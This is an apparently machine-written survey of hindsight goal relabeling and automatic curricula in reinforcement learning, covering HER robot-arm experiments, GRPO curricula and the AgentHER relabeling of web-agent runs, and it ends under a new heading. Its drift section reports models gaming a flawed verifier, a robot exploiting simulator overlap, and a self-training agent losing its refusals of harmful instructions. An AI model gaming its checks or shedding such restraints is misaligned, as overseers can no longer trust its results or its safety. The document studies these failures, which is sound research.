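# Hindsight Goal Relabeling and Automatic Curricula: How Agents Learn from Rare Successes, and Whether They Keep the Intended Goal

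## Learning from rare success: terms, methods and the question of drift

Hindsight goal relabeling and automatic curricula are two families of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. Both address the problem that an agent learns almost nothing when its designer rewards only complete success and it almost never succeeds. Relabeling treats the state that a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal. An automatic curriculum supplies tasks that start easy and grow harder as the agent improves. Researchers have used these methods on simulated mazes and robot arms, and now use closely related methods to train language models, some of which write their own exercises.

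Both methods also have the agent practise tasks that differ from the one its designer specified. A relabeled episode trains the agent to reach a state nobody chose as a goal, and a generated exercise at best approximates the real task. Whether this practice leads agents to pursue goals their designers did not intend is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines "unintended goals".

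### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A robot that has to find the exit of a maze can illustrate the basic terms. At every step the robot is in a *state* (here, its position), takes an *action* (a move in one of four directions) and receives a *reward*, a number that the designer's program computes. One attempt, from the entrance until the robot reaches the exit or runs out of time, is an *episode*, and the record of its states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. The aim is to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode (Jaeger and Geiger, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Many algorithms discount later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99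 per step reduces a final reward of 1 to 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher discounted return.

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and an episode is one complete answer. A *verifier*, a program such as a code executor or proof checker, then marks the answer right or wrong.

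A *value function* estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given state onward. One standard way to learn it updates the estimate V(s) after every step from a state s to a next state s′ with reward r:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here η is a small step size and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the old estimate. Repeated updates pass the value of the exit backward through the maze, one position at a time.

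An *on-policy* method learns only from actions that the current policy chose, while an *off-policy* method can also learn from actions that another policy chose, such as an earlier version of the agent or a human demonstrator. Off-policy methods therefore usually keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they reuse. Relabeling depends on this ability to learn from past experience.

A *sparse reward* is given only when the agent fully achieves the task. Designers could instead reward partial progress, a practice called reward shaping, but this can teach the agent the wrong behavior. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Shaping terms of one mathematical form provably leave the best policy unchanged, though the designer still has to know in advance which states are promising. Rewarding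 only the finished task avoids this problem, but most episodes then give no reward.

### Why rare success stops learning

Suppose the maze has ten forks with two branches each, and one wrong turn ends the attempt. A robot that turns at random gets through about once in a thousand episodes. If all its value estimates start at zero, the reward r and the estimates V(s) and V(s′) are zero on every step of a failed episode, so the bracket in the update rule is zero too. The estimates therefore stay at zero until the robot first succeeds.

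Methods that compare attempts with one another also learn nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. The most familiar is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) sets out the arithmetic. For each problem, the model generates a group of answers, say eight. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in eight is right, the mean is 0.125, the right answer has an advantage of about +2.5, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.35. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem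 contributes nothing to the update.

The share of a learner's attempts at a task that succeed is its *solve rate*. At solve rate p, a group of G attempts comes out all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight this gives:

| Solve rate | Chance that the group contains both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
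| 0.999 | 0.8% |

Larger groups help only to a limited extent. At a solve rate of 0.001, even a thousand attempts contain no success 37% of the time. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Koyluoglu ran a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any further training, and on 51.4% of them it got either none or all eight answers right. Drawing problems at random from that pool would waste about half the computing used to generate answers.

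*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) examines how learning slows as success gets rarer, using a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. When the agent starts far away, training time grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d², where d is the initial distance measured in units of the effective target size. By that formula, moving the start from three target sizes away to six makes learning more than 100,000 times slower. Spreading the movement over more time steps before the reward arrives barely matters; it only adds a later phase in which the agent straightens its path. This second result depends partly on the model, in which moves simply add up and many different sequences end in the same place. Extra time steps would matter more in a maze full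 of forks. When the situations the agent faces vary enough, learning itself temporarily increases exploration, which acts as an implicit curriculum, and the slowdown becomes polynomial instead of exponential.

If solve rates near zero and near one are both useless, the best tasks should lie in between. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives two intuitions for aiming at a solve rate of one half. First, the variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, and this peaks at p = 0.5. Second, a group of G answers with k correct contains k(G − k) pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A group of eight has sixteen such pairs when four answers are correct, seven when one is, and none when none are. Neither intuition is a proof, as the paper acknowledges, and noisy rewards can shift the best value somewhat. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows theoretically that, for several common algorithms,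 the estimated direction of improvement becomes mostly noise as the solve rate approaches 0% or 100%.

The practical gains are real but smaller than the arithmetic might suggest. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems into nine bins by the untrained model's score out of eight, keeps a running estimate of how mixed each bin's results are, and draws mostly from the most mixed bins. It removed between 55% and 96% of the uninformative groups. Accuracy on held-out problems started at 37.5% and peaked at 41.6% with random selection and 42.9% with Koyluoglu's method.

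A middling solve rate is also a poor test of whether a task is worth learning. A model guessing coin tosses would always have a solve rate of one half, which maximizes p(1 − p), but it would learn nothing from the task. Conversely, a problem that the model still fails but has nearly worked out may be more useful for training than its solve rate indicates.

### Changing the goal, or changing the task

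Relabeling needs an agent that can pursue more than one goal. A *goal-conditioned policy* receives the goal as an input alongside the state, so the same network can direct the agent to the exit, the entrance or the north-east corner. Earlier systems kept a separate policy or value function for each goal and shared experience among them, according to a survey by Colas and colleagues, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Later work used a single network, which can apply what it learned about one goal to others, including goals that were not in its training. The usual sparse reward for such an agent is 1 if the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise.

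Suppose the robot sets out for the exit but ends up in the north-east corner. The episode failed to reach the exit but counts as a success at reaching the corner, so the agent can store it a second time with the corner as its goal and the reward recomputed. This is *relabeling*, and its best-known form is Hindsight Experience Replay, from the 2017 paper of the same name by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, explains that the replay buffer holds almost only failures early in training, and that relabeled episodes supply the missing successes. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains why the substitution is legitimate. The goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so the record of moves and consequences stays valid under a new goal, provided that a reward function can score any substituted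 goal. The agent might have moved differently had it been aiming for the corner, so the relabeled episode is off-policy data. Relabeling is also a bet that practice at reaching the places the robot stumbles into will eventually help it reach the exit.

The other remedy changes the tasks the agent attempts and leaves the record of its attempts unchanged. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) defines an *automatic curriculum* as a mechanism that adapts the distribution of training data to the agent's current capabilities. A *teacher* component selects or creates tasks, and a *student* trains on them. Language models in these roles are usually called the *proposer* and *solver*. The teacher can start the robot one step from the exit and move it back as it improves, pick nearer goals, build simpler mazes or choose weaker opponents. Some systems, such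 as POET, keep generating new environments indefinitely. The paper defines the teacher's objective as the student's performance on a set of target tasks after training. This is hard to optimize directly, so in practice teachers maximize a surrogate such as recent progress, diversity or intermediate difficulty. The surrogate may not include the target tasks at all, in which case nothing keeps the curriculum directed toward them.

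### Four meanings of drift

*Task drift* occurs when the generated tasks move away from those the designer cares about. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, the teacher, to write theorem-proving exercises for another, the student. Without a component that scored exercises for relevance and clarity, the teacher collapsed into writing convoluted statements that did not help the student. Such exercises are *degenerate tasks*, which earn the teacher its reward without teaching the student anything useful.

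A learner can also *exploit its reward*, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. Some models simply listed the eastbound trains by name, and a flaw in the verifier's check let those answers pass. Task drift can happen even when the check is sound. In the experiment of Bailey and colleagues, the proof checker verified every proof correctly while the exercises degenerated. The same event can still be both, since a proposer that drifts into useless problems is usually exploiting its own reward.

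In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a *proxy goal*, one that produced the same behavior as the designer's *true goal* in most of training. This can happen even when the reward is correct throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. If the agent had played incompetently after the change, that would have been a different and less worrying failure.

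The last meaning is *loss of safety training*, in which new training erodes restraints the model already had. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that SEAgent, a computer-use agent that trains on a curriculum built from its own failures, explicitly refused harmful instructions before this training and carried them out afterwards. The agent may have lost a habit of refusing that the new tasks never exercised, without acquiring any new goal.

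### What each kind of evidence can show

Most research on relabeling and curricula trains agents with and without a method and compares their success rates. Done carefully, these experiments establish that the method caused the improvement. This can take many training runs. Koyluoglu needed 168, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method in each configuration, because such settings can change which method appears to win. But a success rate on the designer's own test tasks doesn't reveal most kinds of drift. The coin-collecting agent would have passed any test that left the coin in its usual place. Researchers have to test for drift specifically, as Helff and colleagues did when they trained two identical models with different verifiers. One verifier checked only the labels of the given trains, while the other also renamed the trains so that a list of names no longer worked. The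 model trained with the first verifier increasingly learned to cheat and the other did not, which shows that the verifier caused the difference, at least for puzzles of this type.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an adversarial method of choosing training levels rules out goal misgeneralization, provided that training is nearly ideal and the reward remains reliable in the rare levels where pursuing the proxy no longer achieves the true goal. A *level* is one concrete configuration of an environment, such as a particular maze, and the method chooses levels based on *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. In the paper's experiments, existing regret-based algorithms were more robust than ordinary training but still misgeneralized in some cases, so testing is still needed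 to find out how close a real algorithm comes to the theoretical result.

Some failures take time to appear. Bailey and colleagues say they saw the exercise-writer degrade only because they trained for longer than earlier studies had, with more than 230 passes over their target problems in the main experiment. The absence of drift in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a long run won't drift. Long runs are also expensive, so few groups can repeat them with one factor changed, and it is often unclear which factor mattered.

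The most direct way to check whether a model has lost restraints is to measure its safety before and after training. Shao and colleagues scored models on standard tests of harmful behavior before and after self-training. In one experiment, they also scored the model at every tenth step of a 200-step run, which shows when the decline happens as well as how large it is. This comparison alone cannot show that the self-generated tasks caused the decline, because any further training on mathematics or code might make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Separating the two explanations would require a second model trained for the same length of time on tasks chosen by people.

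## Relabeling failed episodes: the algorithm and the robot-arm experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and HER stores it as training data for a net in that position.

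Parts of the method predate 2017. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* traces the rescoring of episodes under other goals to work by Kaelbling in 1993. HER builds most directly on the *universal value function approximator*, a single network that estimates the return from a state and a goal, which Schaul and colleagues described in 2015. They drew substitute goals uniformly at random, whereas HER takes them from what the agent has reached, usually in the same episode.

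### The algorithm

A goal g in HER is a yes-or-no test on states, where f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies g and 0 if it doesn't. The test may ignore most of the state. For example, if the state is a position (x, y) and the designer cares only about x, the goal is a single number and any value of y passes. To work out what a failed episode achieved, HER also needs a map m from each state to a goal which that state satisfies, so that f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every s. In the position example, m(x, y) = x. For a robot arm that moves a box, m(s) is the box's position.

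The reward is −1 for each step where the goal is not satisfied and 0 once it is, so faster success gives a higher return. *SUN* reports that the 1-or-0 reward from the previous section worked better in its experiments.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal g, and run an episode with the current policy plus some random noise for exploration.
2. Store each step in the replay buffer as a record of state, goal, action, reward and next state, with g as the goal.
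3. Choose one or more substitute goals g′ that the agent has reached, recompute the reward under g′, and store the step again with g′ in place of g.
4. Draw random batches from the buffer, in which original and relabeled records are mixed, and update the network.

When the agent has a small set of possible actions, the update can come from the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm best known for playing Atari games. Its network Q(s, a, g) estimates the return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. For each record, training moves that estimate toward the target

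y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state s′. The target therefore doesn't depend on what the agent did next, so the network can learn from off-policy records. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from the same group, point out that relabeled records are unusually far off-policy. Ordinary replay data comes from a slightly older version of the same policy, but relabeling replaces the network's goal input outright. The technique also credits actions whose results were partly luck, which is the source of hindsight bias, discussed in a later section.

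### A three-bit episode

The paper's first test is a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row.

In an example with n = 3, the start is 000 and the target is 111. An untrained agent flips bit 1, then bit 3, then bit 1 again, and finishes at 001. An ordinary replay buffer would hold the first three records below. HER adds the other three by replacing the goal with the final state, 001.

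| State | Goal | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 111 | flip bit 1 | −1 | 100 |
| 100 | 111 | flip bit 3 | −1 | 101 |
| 101 | 111 | flip bit 1 | −1 | 001 |
| 000 | 001 | flip bit 1 | −1 | 100 |
| 100 | 001 | flip bit 3 | −1 | 101 |
| 101 | 001 | flip bit 1 | 0 | 001 |

Every action looks equally bad when the goal is 111, but when the goal is 001, the last action earns a reward of 0, so its estimated value ends up higher than the others. Later updates pass that value back to state 100. The route is a detour, since flipping bit 3 at the start would have reached 001 in one step. An agent that only imitated its relabeled successes would copy the detour. The maximum in the DQN target lets the agent switch to the direct flip once it estimates a higher value for that action.

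With three bits, a random agent would soon hit the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and the agent would never get a reward other than −1. Rewarding it for visiting new states doesn't solve this, because it already visits many different rows and there are too many to cover. In the experiment, plain DQN solved the problem for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 rows. DQN with relabeling solved it for up to 50 bits, or about 10^15 rows, nearly all of which the agent can't have visited.

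Bit-flipping is a favorable case for relabeling, though, because every row is an equally sensible goal and one simple rule, flipping a bit that differs from the goal, works for all of them. A network that learns this rule from the rows it reaches by chance can apply it to the target.

### Pushing, sliding and picking up

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm, with its fingers locked, has to push a box across a table to a target position. In sliding, the target is out of reach on a long, slippery table, so the arm must hit a puck with the right force. In pick-and-place, the target is in the air. In all three tasks, the goal is the object's target position, and an episode succeeds if the object ends within 7 cm of it, or 20 cm for sliding. The box and the puck are each 5 cm wide.

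An arm's movements vary continuously, so DQN can't choose among them by taking a maximum over a list of actions. The team instead used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm with two networks. One outputs an action, and the other estimates that action's return. Training adjusts the first network toward actions with high estimated returns.

Across five random seeds, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced some progress on sliding but none on the other two. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly after two and a half to six hours of training on eight processor cores. The learning algorithm was the same with and without relabeling, so relabeling almost certainly made the difference.

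At first, the team could not train any policy for pick-and-place until they recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half the training episodes there, a simple case of the reverse curricula discussed later. They then found that they didn't need the recorded state if some targets were on the table and others in the air, and Plappert and colleagues dropped it. Neither paper explains why mixing target heights works. A likely reason is that an arm that can't yet grasp can still learn to push the box to targets on the table, which keeps the gripper near the box, where it is most likely to grasp it by accident.

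A different problem arose in the pushing task, where the agent learned to press the box into the table so that the contact forces would pop it out onto the target. This was possible because the simulator lets objects overlap slightly, and the team stopped it by penalizing the depth of overlap. By the definitions in the previous section, the agent was exploiting its reward. Relabeling does not prevent this, because the success test checks only the box's position, not how it got there, whether the goal is the original or a relabeled one.

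Another experiment kept the same target in every episode, to represent a designer who cares about only one goal. HER still did much better than DDPG alone. It learned faster when the target varied between episodes, so the team recommends training on many goals even when only one matters. This supports the assumption behind relabeling that practice on other goals helps with the intended one, at least when the goals are positions on a table.

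The team also tried replacing the sparse reward with shaped ones based on the distance between the object and the target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any of these rewards. The team suggests that distance is a poor measure of success, and that penalizing the agent for moving the box the wrong way discourages exploration. Some agents learned not to touch the box. In the 2018 follow-up, however, HER did learn from distance-based rewards on similar tasks, though less well than from sparse ones. Plappert and colleagues think a sparse return is easier to estimate because the network only has to separate success from failure. They add that a distance reward pushes the arm straight toward the target when it might do better to get a proper grip first.

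The same follow-up also tested a simulated robot hand with 24 joints, which had to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a given orientation. DDPG alone often learned nothing, but with HER it succeeded at least partly on every object. The pen, however, remained unsolved because it slips and gets stuck between the fingers.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot without further training. It failed in three of five trials because it had trained on exact box positions and could not handle small errors in the camera's estimate. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in five of five. With only ten trials, all three failures would have fallen in the first group about one time in twelve even if the retraining had made no difference. The setup was also easier than it sounds, because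 the camera located the box only once, at the start. From then on the policy ran in a simulator and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles, so the policy could not have responded if the real box had slipped.

### Which reached states make good goals

Step 3 of the algorithm does not specify which reached states to use, so the paper compares four rules. *Final* uses the last state of the episode. *Future* uses k random states from the same episode that came after the step being relabeled. *Episode* uses k random states from anywhere in the episode, and *random* uses k states from all of training so far.

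Every rule except the random rule solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. Only the future rule also solved sliding, and it did best with k at 4 or 8. With k = 4, four fifths of the records in the buffer carry substitute goals. Performance fell when k rose above 8, because records with the original goals became too scarce.

The advantage of the "future" strategy makes sense because an action can affect only the states that come after it. In sliding, the puck's final position depends on one brief hit. A record from after the hit, relabeled with the puck's position before it, contains no useful information about how to hit the puck.

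The rule has lasted. *SUN* still uses it as one component of a 2026 exploration method.

### The implicit curriculum and its limit

Early in training, the policy is nearly random and doesn't get far, so the substitute goals lie close to the starting state. As the policy improves, it reaches more distant states, and the substitute goals move further out. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. It doesn't need a teacher to schedule it or, unlike many explicit curricula, control over where episodes start.

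*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) used the same effect for agents that aren't told the goal and have to infer it from recent experience. Giving each record its own substitute goal would make that inference impossible, so the method relabels a whole batch of records with one shared task. On several navigation problems, it did about as well as training with a shaped reward, which such agents had previously needed.

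However, nothing steers the implicit curriculum toward the designer's goal. It helps with a distant goal only if the goals the agent reaches happen to spread in that direction. According to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lyu and Sato, 2024), the chance that random exploration reaches the task's goal falls exponentially with distance, and an agent that never reaches it learns only from its failures.

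In the extreme case, the arm never touches the box. The map m returns the box's position, which is then the same at the end of the episode as at the start. After relabeling, every step counts as a success regardless of what the arm did, so the agent learns nothing about moving boxes. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, report this on a simulated task called Arm Push Hard. Their agent rarely made first contact with the cube and settled on these trivial goals, a failure they describe as common to most goal-conditioned algorithms. This was less likely in the 2017 experiments because the box started within a 30 cm square centered directly under the gripper, where the arm could easily bump into it by moving randomly.

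Relabeling can give little benefit even when the agent gets past first contact. *VaDar* (2026) tested it on a multi-stage manipulation task from the LIBERO robot benchmark. The agent started with a policy that imitated demonstrations and already succeeded some of the time, but HER barely raised its success rate. HER did no better when an oracle supplied a suitable goal state for each stage. The paper notes that HER is usually tested on reaching, pick-and-place and mazes, where any state is a reasonable goal. In a multi-stage task, most states in a failed attempt are useless as goals.

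Researchers have also tried to deliberately expand the area an agent can reach. Lyu and Sato describe an earlier method, maximum entropy gain exploration, in which the agent heads for places it has reached before but rarely visited, until the area it can reach covers the designer's goals. Their own method extends back-stepping experience replay, which adds an invented move from B to A to the buffer for each move the agent makes from A to B. Lyu and Sato adapt this to sparse rewards by labeling the invented move with a goal from earlier in the episode and by drawing substitute goals from several other sources. This improved learning in several mazes, especially symmetrical ones, but they tested it only in environments where every move can be perfectly reversed. The original back-stepping method can also approximate the reverse move in partly reversible systems, but some actions, such as dropping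 a glass, can't be reversed.

### Goal-conditioned learning in 2025 and 2026

HER is still widely used, increasingly as a component or a baseline. Some recent work keeps relabeling and tries to learn more from each episode. In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) add two terms to the training objective. One encourages the policy to repeat actions that reached a relabeled goal. The other keeps the policy close to a blend of the actions that a slightly older copy of it would take toward the goals the episode passed through. When they removed one term at a time, the second proved more important. This second term can provide actions for a goal the agent has never reached, which pure imitation can't.

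Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, use an explicit curriculum to choose which episodes to replay. Each episode's score is the diversity of the positions it covers plus λ times its closeness to its original goal. λ starts at 0.1 and grows by 1% per unit of training time, or by 0.5% if the agent's success rate is low and 2% if it is high. After 100 units, λ would be about 0.16 for a struggling agent and 0.72 for a successful one, so the struggling agent keeps replaying varied episodes for longer. They report faster learning and higher final success than with other ways of selecting experience.

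A bigger departure is *contrastive* reinforcement learning, which drops the reward function. It trains a network to distinguish states that the agent reached later in the same episode from states drawn at random from the buffer. The resulting score estimates

log [ probability of reaching g after action a in state s ] − log [ how common g is in the buffer ]

If a goal is ten times as common after some action as it is in general, the action's score for that goal is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. The policy favors actions with high scores. Like HER, this method treats whatever the agent reached as a goal, but it has no reward to recompute and doesn't have to pass value backward one step at a time.

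Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that contrastive learning benefits from very deep networks. With up to 64 layers, it beat all their baselines on eight of ten simulated tasks. Two of those baselines used HER, and neither improved with more than four layers. The twofold to fiftyfold improvements that the paper highlights are over shallow contrastive networks, not over HER. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to reach a target and stay there. The 4-layer network kept it near the target for about 13 of 1,000 steps, and the 64-layer network for 649. The deep network took 11 hours to train, compared with 0.6 hours for the HER baseline.

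The same paper includes an experiment relevant to the implicit curriculum. One network gathered all the data, and two others, one deep and one shallow, only learned from it. When a shallow network that explored poorly gathered the data, the deep learner did about as badly as the shallow one, so its extra capacity did not make up for the data's limited coverage.

Contact with objects remains difficult even for contrastive methods. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) argue that most randomly chosen future states fall well before or well after the moment of contact, so they provide little information about how the contact changed the object's motion. Their method favors future states in which the gripper and the object are about as far apart as they would be when touching. The designer has to supply this distance. The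 table compares this method and Lei and colleagues' method with HER. The baseline is DDPG with HER for Lei and colleagues, and soft actor-critic (SAC) with HER for Shen and colleagues. SAC is a newer off-policy algorithm that also encourages varied actions.

| Task | Success with HER | Success with the newer method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch pushing | 10.2% | 60.5% | Lei and colleagues |
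| Fetch pick-and-place | 15.3% | 35.4% | Lei and colleagues |
| Robot hand, reaching | 23.4% | 75.5% | Lei and colleagues |
| MetaWorld pushing | 0.4% | 73.0% | Shen and colleagues |
| MetaWorld pick-and-place | 0.4% | 57.0% | Shen and colleagues |
| Air hockey, simulated | 39.8% | 74.2% | Shen and colleagues |
| Air hockey, physical robot | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | Shen and colleagues |

These gains should be interpreted cautiously. HER scores about 10% on Fetch pushing here, but it solved the same task almost perfectly in 2017. Training length probably explains much of the gap, since Lei and colleagues use epochs of 2,000 steps, while one epoch in the 2017 experiments contained at least 40,000. Their figures may therefore reflect learning speed more than final performance. In every row, the team that ran the HER baseline was also promoting a competing method. Still, several groups found gains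 over HER. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) also reports that SAC with HER did substantially worse than a contrastive method on four tasks in which a failure such as a fall ends the episode.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues instead train a network to predict how many steps the agent will need to reach a goal. An episode that doesn't reach the goal still shows that reaching it takes longer than the episode lasted. With 32 layers, the method clearly beat 64-layer contrastive learning on seven of twelve tasks, and its largest gains were in mazes.

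Their experiments also show a weakness in counting a goal as achieved once the agent reaches it. The simulated humanoid, trained only to reach the target as soon as possible, threw itself at the target and fell over. Its success rate was 100%, yet it spent almost no time at the target. A robot arm trained the same way hit the cube so hard that it shot past its destination. Both agents had done what the test required, so the success rate alone did not reveal the problem. When the researchers redefined success as staying at the goal for 20 or 32 consecutive steps, both problems disappeared or nearly disappeared.

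Relabeling also requires a way to tell, from a state alone, which goals it satisfies. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested HER on three tasks with camera images in place of exact positions. Comparing pixels is an unreliable measure of success, so the agent received a positive reward only when the achieved state matched the goal state exactly. It learned to move its gripper to a target but made no meaningful progress on the two tasks that involved objects. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) loosens the requirement by relabeling each episode with a set of goals instead of a single fixed one. The 2017 formulation allowed something similar, since the test f_g can ignore part of the state, but the designer had to decide in advance which part.

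## Relabeling when the goal is written in language: tests on software agents and robots

The Fetch arm's goals were positions, so a formula could turn any final state into a goal. When the goal is an instruction in words, this works only in special cases. In one such case, from *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), a model has to reach a target number through several steps of arithmetic. If it reaches a different number, the method writes that number into the prompt as the target. If a robot is told to "put the green container in the bowl" but puts a roll of tape there instead, no such substitution exists, and another model has to write an instruction that fits what happened.

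When the goal is written in language, one model proposes the substitute goal and a model also judges whether the episode achieved it. The original algorithm assumes both steps are reliable, but a model can get either one wrong. Several substitute goals can also be correct for the same episode. An agent that bought a plane ticket has fulfilled "visit an airline's website", "book a flight" and "book the 9 a.m. flight for $340", and each would teach it something different.

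### AgentHER: rewriting the request after a failed run

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applied relabeling to software agents. It used runs from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model deliberately chosen to be weak. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab, the model produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs. On ToolBench, where agents call online services, it produced 5,000 failed and 2,000 successful runs.

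One failed run began with a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus, open on Sundays after 9 pm. The agent found a highly rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, but no Italian restaurant in the city had a star. The pipeline processed the run in four steps:

1. A detector classified the failure as a violated constraint and gave the run a weight of 0.78. The pipeline discards runs weighted below 0.3, which contain major errors such as invented observations or catastrophic misuse of a tool.
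2. A model listed what the agent had achieved, using only facts that appeared in its observations.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request that the run would satisfy, for the best-rated Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, with its rating and opening hours. It saw the original request only as a guide to style, and rated its own proposal at 0.83.
4. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked the new request against the run and rated it at 0.88. Both ratings passed the threshold, so the pair entered the training data.

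GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts at each run. If all fail, the published algorithm can still accept a request that GPT-4o-mini rated slightly below the threshold, without the second judge's approval. On WebArena, the pipeline accepted 2,144 of the 3,000 failed runs, for a total of $2.98.

The model trains on each accepted pair in two ways. It learns to imitate the run when given the new request, and it trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred option relative to a rejected one. The preferred option is the run under the new request, and the rejected option is the same run under the original request.

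The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed by two of the four models that Ding trained. None of the WebArena test tasks had been used to collect runs. Agent Workflow Memory, the strongest competing method, extracts reusable procedures from successful runs.

| Training data | WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena, GPT-4o | ToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B | ToolBench, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 13.7 | 44.6 | 53.2 |
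| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9 | 18.0 | 54.8 | 61.4 |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 | 22.3 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Successful runs plus Agent Workflow Memory | 22.4 | 25.6 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 | 29.9 | 72.6 | 75.4 |

Only part of this 8.7-point gain depends on the new requests matching the runs. When Ding gave the failed runs random requests, Qwen2.5-7B still completed 20.4% of the WebArena tasks, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. The model presumably learns something about operating a website even from mismatched runs. The other 6.1 points required matching requests.

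Ding repeated the process twice, relabeling new failures from the improved 7B model each time, but success rose only slightly, to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of usable failures fell each time, from 71.5% to 66.0%, so an agent that already does well may have less to gain from relabeling.

### How often the new request is wrong

Three doctoral students checked a sample of the accepted pairs and rated 97.1% valid on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. The WebArena sample had four errors among 137 pairs, so the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the error rate was 5.9% (ten of 169). Without a confidence threshold, the error rate was 15%, and the trained model's success rate fell from 26.5% to 22.3%.

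The students decided whether each run was a correct and complete demonstration of the new request. They didn't see the original request, so these percentages don't measure how much of the user's intent the new request kept. In the restaurant example, the judges wrote that the star and the late opening hours are absent from the new request and "therefore satisfied vacuously".

Another published example looks like an error. A user asked for open GitLab issues that had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recently updated ones, got 8, and reported that there were 8 open issues and no stale ones. The new request asks for all open issues assigned to the user. Both judges accepted it because the agent had retrieved 11 issues, but its final answer mentions only 8, so a model that imitates this run learns to leave out the other three. The answer to the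 original request was probably wrong too, since three issues had failed the filter for recent updates, but the pipeline recorded that no stale issues existed and treated the failure as minor.

### Learning from Hindsight: judging robot videos

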